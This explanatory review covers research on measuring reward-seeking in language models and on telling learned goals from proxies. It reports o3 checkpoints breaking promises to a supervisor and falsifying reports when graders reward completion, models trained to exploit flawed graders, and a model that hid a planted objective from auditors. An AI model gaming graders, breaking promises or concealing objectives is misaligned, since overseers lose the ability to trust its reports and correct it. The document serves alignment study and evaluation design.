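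The researchers blame this version's training rather than the measure. The original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader, and separate checks showed that the user version had learned its target least well. It had also moved toward the user compared with the original model. This explanation is plausible, but it means the sign of a single gap is not fully reliable. The measure is better supported for comparing a model before and after training, and the main results are comparisons of this kind.

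### o3 over the course of reinforcement learning

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run in the o3 family. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

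On average, the gap in favor of the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever party opposed it. Gaps between the other parties, such as users against leadership, changed much less. If later checkpoints had just absorbed the documents better, or had become more obedient to any authority, we would expect those gaps to grow as well, so this comparison rules out both explanations.

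The increase was clear on the short Python problems and on a task involving a promise, but weaker and sometimes absent on longer programming exercises and on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma. The researchers don't know why. The models may have given less weight to the grader on those tasks, or may have failed to recall what they had read. Finetuned copies could often repeat the invented facts when questioned but did not always use them in a complicated task.

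Programming style is harmless, so the researchers also tried documents about honesty. In one version the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and in the other the two preferences are swapped. The copies then had to promise a supervisor that they wouldn't use a certain tool, on a task that they could complete only by using it. These are the rates at which they broke the promise:

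| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference | Log-odds gap (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The last column is calculated from the published rates. For the late checkpoint, the log odds are log(0.87/0.13), about 1.90, and log(0.09/0.91), about −2.31, a difference of 4.2. Swapping the beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one.

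A model that always put its developers first would have shown the opposite pattern, breaking the promise when the leadership wanted the task completed, and a model committed to honesty would have kept it in both cases. The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded completion changed little, possibly because the model already expected graders to do so. Most of the difference came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. The gap was also small at the early checkpoint and large at the late checkpoint in a second task, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report.

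The honesty documents contrast the grader only with the leadership. The gap depends on the difference in their influence, so it would grow if the grader's influence rose or if the leadership's fell. In the programming style experiment, the gaps between the other parties stayed stable, which makes a fall in the leadership's influence a less likely explanation. The honesty experiment has no such comparison.

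The checkpoints come from one run in one model family, and the amount of reinforcement learning increases between them, so these results don't show a trend with model size. Someone comparing released models could easily mistake the effect of more reinforcement learning for an effect of size. The checkpoints also had no safety training, so the rates don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

### Models trained to exploit their graders

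Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. It doesn't require reward-seeking, because a model can learn one trick and repeat it without taking the grader into account. But a model that has learned to find many such flaws would likely base its behavior on what its grader rewards.

Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, supplied two models that it had trained on programming tasks with exploitable grading. Højmark and colleagues had no part in that training. On the short Python problems, they measured how much more often each model used comprehensions when the grader was the party that preferred them, averaged over the three opposing parties:

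| Model | Original | After training on exploitable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The smaller increase for Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fits Redwood's impression that this model had learned grader exploitation less thoroughly. The documents never mentioned the flaws that either model had learned to exploit, so a set of narrow tricks doesn't explain the change. Results were similar on most other tasks. The main exception was Kimi K2.5 on the promise task, where the estimates were very uncertain because one of the style features almost never appeared.

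The direction of the change is more informative than the comparison between models, because the documents were all about OpenAI's grader and leadership. There is no obvious reason for a model from another company to treat either as its own.

### What the gap leaves open

The gap is a relative measure, so a gap of zero could mean that a model ignores both parties or gives them equal weight. Højmark and colleagues also note that a party they didn't include, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence behavior more than the grader does. Differences in how believable the documents are could favor one party, but they can't explain a change between checkpoints, because every checkpoint read the same documents.

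A finding of no reward-seeking in a new model would be hard to interpret. The researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap might only mean that the recipe didn't suit the model. They also assume that finetuning changes only the intended beliefs, and they did not broadly compare the original and finetuned models on unrelated tasks. More capable models might notice that a belief is artificial and stop acting on it, which would be another form of the problem of models recognizing tests.

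Most of the tasks were short, and the results apply only to the kinds of task tested. A model may think about graders when it writes code, where unit tests are a familiar sign of grading, but hardly at all in conversation.

*RL creates split personas*, a forum post, explains this dependence on context differently. It argues that reinforcement learning teaches a model to adopt whichever persona earned the most reward in similar situations, where a persona includes both habits and beliefs. Suppose some difficult coding tasks reward cheating. Training on other tasks cancels out the general lesson that cheating is acceptable, but not the narrower lesson that it is acceptable in difficult coding tasks. The model then behaves well in most settings and badly in a few, without having an overall aim of pleasing graders.

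The post offers this as a way of thinking about the problem and reports no new experiments. It draws on cases that don't look much like grader-pleasing, such as a model trained to respond absurdly whenever a prompt contains a trigger word. There is no need to suppose that such a model imagines a grader who likes absurd answers. A model's beliefs can depend on context in the same way. The post cites Anthropic's account of an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 convinced itself that it was in a simulation while connected to the real internet. If training never rewarded a model for concluding that a situation was real, the model may learn to conclude that situations are simulated.

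But the post concedes that split personas don't explain why models talk more about graders as training continues. It tentatively suggests, giving the idea about a 30% chance, that "the grader would want this" is a convenient excuse for whatever earns reward. One of the researchers behind the contrastive method replied that excuses are probably part of the explanation. He also pointed out that reasoning about graders appears to raise a model's reward even when the behavior is harmless, which would be enough for training to reinforce that reasoning. He agreed that pleasing graders doesn't explain all bad behavior, and that the method can't give an absolute measure of it.

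The two explanations conflict less than they first appear to. The two copies in each experiment start out identical and differ only in which preferences they read about, so a fixed habit can't explain the gap between them. If a persona is responsible, it must take account of what the grader rewards, at least in coding tasks. A model that Anthropic deliberately trained to exploit flawed graders also looked aligned in tests with no apparent grader, which fits both explanations.

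### An audit of a planted objective

Researchers can also look for the target without knowing in advance what it is. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tried this on a model whose objective they had planted. They taught the model about errors that reward models supposedly make, then trained it to exploit them, so that its hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models. Four teams of researchers who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it. The fourth could talk to the model but had no access to its training data or internal activity.

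The preparation resembles the work on o3, since both models learned from documents what a grader rewards and then acted accordingly. But Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could discover a target, so an audit like theirs can turn up a proxy that nobody thought to test. Højmark and colleagues instead measured the strength of a target they had already named.

Anthropic later described an open version of the model, built on Meta's Llama, for other researchers to study. It pursued the planted objective in situations unlike its training and hid it from automated questioning. Simple methods that used only the model's answers failed to uncover the objective. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many separate features, was more promising. One feature related to reinforcement learning was active when the model exploited the reward models' errors. The team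 did not run a blind audit and was unsure whether the feature would have led investigators to the objective.

A planted objective may also be easier to find than one that emerges in ordinary training, as was true of the flawed programs in the study by Wen and colleagues.

### Grader awareness in internal activity

A model's written reasoning about graders is an incomplete guide to its behavior. On prompts designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in their reasoning in 30 to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of grader awareness in models' internal activity, as they did for evaluation awareness.

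Anthropic reported such signs in two of its 2026 system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. According to Højmark and colleagues' summary, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, linear probes could distinguish training tasks that were easy to exploit from ones that were not. Both this distinction and unspoken reasoning about graders became stronger over training.

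In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of their study, Højmark and colleagues caution that these findings concern awareness and don't measure reward-seeking directly. A model may know that its work will be graded without acting to get a better grade. The Fable 5 system card makes a similar distinction. Most of the time the model seemed only to expect grading, but in some cases it appeared to choose its actions to satisfy a grader.

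When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signal while the model worked, the model's behavior changed and its reward on training tasks fell, so the signal does affect behavior. But the changes were mostly superficial, such as fewer habits of style and presentation that graders tend to reward, and the researchers saw no marked increase in misaligned behavior. The signal was also weaker in ordinary use than in training.

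Reading a model's internal activity doesn't require the model to put its reasoning into words, but it does require finding the right signal. In GENIES, methods that read reward models' representations generalized better than ordinary finetuning but still often failed. Anthropic's researchers could not find grader awareness in Fable 5 with sparse autoencoders, although other methods detected it. They suspect that the concept is too complex for a single feature, or that their way of interpreting features was inadequate. A failure to find the signal in a smaller model would be just as hard to interpret.

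## What a scale study would need to separate the two explanations

Of the experiments described so far, the GENIES tests of reward models come closest to a study that could show whether larger models learn the intended goal or a better proxy. But the models came from more than one project, and each test targeted a single proxy, so a larger model could have passed it by relying on a different one. A study could fix both problems with existing methods, though it would be expensive.

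### A study of summarizers

Suppose researchers train models of five sizes to choose the better of two summaries of a news article. As before, the intended goal is to choose the summary that states only what the article supports. Their plan has five parts.

1. Pretrain every size on the same text, give every size the same alignment training, and repeat the training with several random seeds.
2. Name the proxies in advance and write down which summary each would choose.
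3. Build conflict items for each proxy, including items on which more than one proxy is wrong.
4. Measure separately whether each model can tell which summary is accurate.
5. Take the answer key from a source that had no part in training.

A comparison of image models shows why the training data must be the same across model sizes. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public models that match images to descriptions. One test asks for a person's hair color, with gender as a misleading cue. The researchers scored each model on the group where it did worst, typically blond men, so the score is much like one on conflict items. Across all the models, this score correlated with size at 0.48, but the models also differed in training data and design. In 26 comparisons where only the size of the image network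 varied, the larger model scored 0.56 points lower on average and did worse in 16. In the same comparisons, the larger model gained an average of 2.63 points on ImageNet, an ordinary test of image recognition. Pooling all the models would therefore have credited size with an improvement on the hair-color test that the controlled comparisons don't support.

For the summarizer, one crude proxy is to choose the more polished summary. A better one is to choose the summary whose dates appear in the article. This date proxy is usually right, because an invented date seldom appears in the article, but it fails when a summary attaches a real date to the wrong event. Suppose an article reports that a flood closed a factory on March 3 and that the factory will reopen on May 20. These pairs separate the two proxies from the goal and from each other:

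| Proxy that picks the wrong summary | Accurate summary | Inaccurate summary |
|---|---|---|
| Polish only | "factory flood, opening again May 20" | "After a damaging flood, the factory will reopen on June 20." |
| Dates only | "After a damaging flood, the factory will reopen in late spring." | "factory flood, opening again March 3" |
| Both | "factory flood, opening again late spring" | "After a damaging flood, the factory will reopen on March 3." |

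UrbanCars, another test that Sarridis and colleagues used, also combines two misleading cues, the background and a nearby object. Its images show city or country cars in city or country scenes, next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow. The correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy was only 0.05 on this test, so the apparent benefit of size with one misleading cue did not extend to two.

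Researchers can also plant a proxy in the training data, which guarantees that there is at least one to learn. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) describes experiments like this, with planted features in 10% or 90% of the data. One of the features is a year that has nothing to do with whether the answer is correct.

The study needs a separate measure of competence because a model's behavior depends on both what it knows and what it pursues. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that many pairings of a goal with a model of the world fit the same behavior, so researchers can't recover both from behavior alone without further assumptions. To measure competence, they could ask each model directly when the factory will reopen, or briefly tune a copy to pick accurate summaries. They should not rely on the model's ordinary choices between equally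 polished summaries, because a model that follows the polish proxy would have to guess even if it could read the dates correctly.

The answer key is easier to make. If the researchers write each article from a list of facts, they know which summary is accurate without relying on the labelers or the reward model that supplied the training signal.

The study would need several seeds per model size because identical training can produce opposite rules. If every run of the smallest model followed a proxy and every run of the largest followed the goal, the probability of so clean a split by chance would be 10% with three runs per size and 3% with four, by Fisher's exact test. Four is therefore a sensible minimum. The repeats should include pretraining if the budget allows, because otherwise every run of a given size would start from the same pretrained model and the study would miss variation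 from pretraining.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose competence rises from 0.60 in the smallest model to 0.95 in the largest. The researchers test every model on items where the polish proxy is wrong, and the date proxy happens to agree with the goal on 90% of these items. The table gives the expected scores if the models follow the goal at every size, follow the polish proxy at every size, or switch from polish to dates at the largest size.

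| Competence | Goal | Polish proxy | Switch to dates, all items | Switch to dates, items where dates also mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.05 |

The 0.86 comes from the same sum as a proxy-follower's total score earlier, because the date proxy picks the accurate summary on nine-tenths of these items and the inaccurate one on the rest:

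0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86.

Between the two largest sizes, the overall score jumps from 0.10 to 0.86. On the tenth of the items where the dates also mislead, however, the largest model scores 0.05, which is worse than the smaller model's 0.10. The jump therefore doesn't show that the largest model has learned the goal.

If a model with competence 0.95 followed the goal, it should score 0.95, so a score of 0.86 suggests that it doesn't always follow the goal. Without the separate measure of competence, the model would look like a goal-follower with competence 0.86. Even with that measure, the shortfall has more than one explanation, because a model that follows the goal on a random 90% of the items and the polish proxy on the rest also scores 0.86.

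The two models differ in which items they get wrong. In a test of 300 items, the dates are misleading on 30. The model that follows the date proxy gets 28 or 29 of those 30 wrong, while the model that mixes the goal with polish gets about four wrong.

A proxy that agreed with the goal on 99% of the items would be much harder to notice. A model that followed it would score 0.941, which a test of 300 items can't reliably distinguish from the 0.95 of a model that followed the goal. Only the three items where the proxy and the goal disagree would clearly show which one the model followed.

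### How many items the study needs

If competence is perfect, a model's score on conflict items equals the share on which it follows the goal. Suppose the researchers want to tell a model that follows the goal on 80% of conflict items from one that does so on 90%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success. The number of conflict items they need for each model is

*n* = (1.96√(2 × 0.85 × 0.15) + 0.84√(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1))² / 0.1² ≈ 200.

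If 5% of the items in an ordinary test are conflicts, the researchers need about 4,000 ordinary items per model to get them.

Imperfect competence raises these numbers because it shrinks the gap between the two scores by a factor of 2*c* − 1. At a competence of 0.95, the models score 0.77 and 0.86, and researchers need about 290 conflict items. At 0.75, the models score 0.65 and 0.70, and researchers need almost 1,400. A study that uses the same number of items at every size is therefore weakest for the smallest models. If it finds no change among them, the test may have been too small to detect one.

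The calculation also treats the items as independent. Two hundred items from one template carry less information than two hundred varied ones, because a model that misreads the template will misread them all.

Adding more items doesn't help detect a proxy that nobody thought of. Thirty items are enough to expose the date proxy, but only if the researchers realize that a real date can be attached to the wrong event.

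### The underdetermination argument

The researchers will leave out some proxies, however many they name. This is the basis of a general argument that test scores can't show which target a model follows.

1. A test contains a finite number of inputs, and a model can receive many others.
2. For any test, some proxy calls for the same answers as the goal on every test input and for different answers elsewhere.
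3. A model that follows this proxy and an equally competent model that follows the goal have the same expected score.
4. The score therefore gives no reason to believe that a model follows the goal and not this proxy.

It is easy to construct a proxy that a finite test misses, such as "follow the goal on the test inputs and do something else on all others", but a real model may not be able to follow such a proxy. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) considers models that can detect signs of a test and assumes that they are flexible enough to act on them. He proves that a finite test then identifies only a class of models that behave well when tested, some of which may behave differently elsewhere.

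In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) show that a model can be flexible enough to perform differently on identical questions with different labels. They prepared a model so that training on questions labeled "A" raised its accuracy on such questions from 0.40 to 0.63, but cut its accuracy on identical questions labeled "B" to zero.

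The argument is sound, but a finite test can still provide evidence for the goal by ruling out some proxies. It rules out only those that it distinguishes from the goal. Suppose a researcher initially gives the polish proxy a probability of 60%, the date proxy 20% and the goal 20%. A test on items where only the polish proxy is wrong then rules that proxy out. The date proxy and the goal fit the results equally well, so the probability of each rises from 20% to 50%. More items of the same kind can't raise the probability of the goal any further.

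The same limitation applies to claims that a model has learned a particular proxy. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that other objectives might explain its agents' behavior and claims only that a plausible proxy exists. In 2023, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* described the known examples of goal misgeneralization as "sparse, open to interpretation, and not in themselves harmful".

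### Inferring a reward from behavior

This problem has a mathematical version in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to infer an agent's reward function from its behavior. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) starts from the known result that infinitely many reward functions may fit an agent's behavior in a single environment. Some of this ambiguity is trivial, because doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each never changes what the agent does.

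The remaining ambiguity is real, but better experiments can reduce it. In one example, an agent in a grid of squares always takes the shortest path to square *x*. It may value only *x*, or it may also value square *y* a little and pass through *y* when that doesn't lengthen its path. The experimenter can find out by moving the walls so that *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* at most four. An agent that also values *y* will then go to *y*.

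Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely redesign the environment needs few experiments to learn what an agent values. The experimenter first finds the agent's best and worst states by making it choose between pairs of states. In each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is almost indifferent, which shows how much it values the state. For *N* states and a precision of ε, the number of experiments grows as log(*N*/ε). With 1,000 states and a precision of 0.01, that is about 27 experiments: ten to find the best state, ten to find the worst, and seven to adjust all the gambles at once.

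Conflict items play the same role as these redesigned environments, so the result is encouraging. But it assumes that the agent always acts optimally and that the experimenter has a complete list of the states it might value. A language model makes mistakes. Nobody has a complete list of the features it might value in a summary, so researchers have to guess which experiment to run.

More data of the same kind may not help either. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for several kinds of data, more than one reward function can fit even an infinite amount. These include the comparisons that researchers use to train reward models.

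### Whether simplicity favors the goal

A common reply to the underdetermination argument is that most of the proxies it relies on are absurd. For example, "Choose the accurate summary unless the article mentions a Tuesday" is more complicated than the goal, and no training example favors the extra condition. If training tends to produce simple targets, researchers can reasonably ignore such proxies.

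This reply doesn't work against the date proxy, because checking that a date appears somewhere in an article is simpler than checking that it belongs to the right event. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* argues that learned proxies tend to be easier to learn than the goal, because they may use simpler features or provide more frequent feedback. It compares this to evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who care more about food and love than about their number of descendants.

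Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have used simplicity as a tie-breaker too. When many reward functions fit, a standard method favors one that is zero in most states. In the example with two squares, this method would suggest that the agent values only *x*, but the experiment with new walls would refute that. Amin and Singh therefore prefer running further experiments to devising better rules for choosing among the remaining explanations. Which targets are simple for a network may also change with its size, so a study of scale can't assume that their ranking by simplicity stays fixed.

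### Tests chosen by an adversary

Researchers can also ask someone else to look for any input on which a model departs from the intended goal. This search isn't limited to the proxies the researchers named. If a model that follows a proxy would probably fail such a test, passing it is better evidence that a model learned the goal than passing an ordinary test.

Suppose a model is equally likely to have learned the intended goal or a better proxy, and that a model with the intended goal always passes the test. If a model with the proxy would fail an ordinary held-out test 5% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the model learned the intended goal from 50% to 1 / (1 + 0.95), or about 51%. If a model with the proxy would fail an adversary's test 80% of the time, a pass raises that probability to 1 / (1 + 0.2), or about 83%.

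The researchers could estimate the adversary's success rate by planting proxies in other models, as Anthropic did with one model for its audit, and counting how many the adversary finds. They should do this separately for each model size. If proxies are harder to find in larger models, a pass is weaker evidence that a larger model follows the intended goal, and a rising pass rate may not mean that more of them do.

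Amin and Singh also propose a method for choosing experiments when the options are limited. At each step, it picks the environment that eliminates the most remaining reward functions in the worst case. For language models, the equivalent is to favor items on which the remaining candidate goals disagree most, so that any answer rules out many of them.

The failures the adversary finds should stay out of training until the study is over. Ngo and colleagues warn that once developers start penalizing the misbehavior they catch, it will be hard to tell whether later models behave better or have learned to exploit the reward in subtler ways. Training on the adversary's examples could therefore produce the kind of better proxy the study is trying to detect.

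### Evidence from inside the model

Internal evidence might show whether two models that give the same answers arrive at them in different ways. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, studied a 32-billion-parameter model as it wrote code for a series of small tasks, such as checking a list for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another, whose output encodes the next task. Three tokens before the model began the code for a task, descriptions generated from this output matched the task at least 90% of the time. When the researchers copied the output into an unfinished program in another programming language, the model wrote code for the same task about 87% of the time.

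The prompt stated these tasks, whereas a preference for polished summaries would come from training. Sen Sharma and colleagues also report informative results for rules that a prompt only implies through examples and for a misaligned model's intentions. These cases are closer to what a scale study needs. However, the model could still do most of the tasks when the researchers blocked the 122 heads from reading the instructions. Performance fell sharply only when they blocked a larger set of 250 heads. So finding one representation of a goal doesn't show that it is the only one guiding the model.

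*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more skeptical of internal evidence. It reports an experiment with up to 1,000 small networks, each of which had learned one of two tasks. Classifiers trained on the networks' weights could not identify which task a network had learned. The paper attributes this to the many different ways a network can achieve the same goal. But the classifiers used only the networks' weights, not their activations, so the result doesn't rule out methods like the one Sen Sharma and colleagues used.

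For the summarizer, the most useful experiment would be to look for the model's representation of which event each date belongs to, then suppress it. A model that follows the goal should become less sure of its choices even on ordinary pairs, while one that only checks whether the dates appear should be largely unaffected. This could distinguish the two models on items where they give the same answer. The experiments that changed models' beliefs about their graders use a similar idea for a single proxy.

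### If only behavior matters

One might object that a study doesn't need to go this far. If a proxy calls for the same behavior as the goal on every input that a model will ever receive, it makes no practical difference which of the two the model follows. Amin and Singh similarly regard reward functions that lead to the same behavior in every environment as different descriptions of the same incentives. Skalse and colleagues likewise say that ambiguity isn't a problem if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same outcomes in the intended use.

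This view is right about a proxy that never diverges from the goal. But it is hard to know that a proxy never will, because a model in use receives inputs that no test covered. Suppose a proxy diverges on one request in 10,000. A test of 1,000 random requests has less than a 10% chance of including one of these, but a service that handles 10 million requests a day will receive about 1,000 a day.

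Those figures apply when people use the model under the test conditions. When conditions change, earlier agreement may guarantee very little. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability, and its true reward is 1 in either case. A learned reward of 11 for A and −9 for B has the same average, so an agent that maximizes it behaves as it should. If the action starts to lead to A 60% of the time, the true average is still 1, but the learned average becomes 0.6 × 11 − 0.4 × 9 = 3. The agent may now choose this action over better ones.

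Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For many kinds of data, the learned reward can have any average value wherever the new probabilities differ from the old. The theorem assumes that rewards vary with the outcome of an action, and it doesn't determine which of the possible rewards an algorithm will learn.

Even a model with the right goal can be unpredictable in new conditions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, use goals and beliefs only as descriptions that predict behavior, so someone who thinks only behavior matters should still take their argument seriously. In their example, an AI system aims for the best average outcome and knows exactly how two treatments work in its current patients. Doctors then consider using it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure constant.

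The existing data fit two accounts of how blood pressure affects the outcome. On one account, the first treatment would succeed in 20% of the new patients and the second in 80%. On the other, the first would succeed in 80% and the second in 40%. The system might have learned either account, so its past behavior doesn't show which treatment it would choose. Bellot and colleagues also work out when past behavior does rule out a choice. It is more likely to do so if the new condition was already common in the data.

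Researchers who care only about behavior would therefore still need most of the study, but they would report its results differently. They would draw test items from the conditions in which people will use the model and set an upper limit on how often its behavior departs from the goal. If they found no departures in 3,000 random requests, they could say with 95% confidence that the rate for requests of that kind is below one in 1,000. They could not give this limit for other kinds of request.
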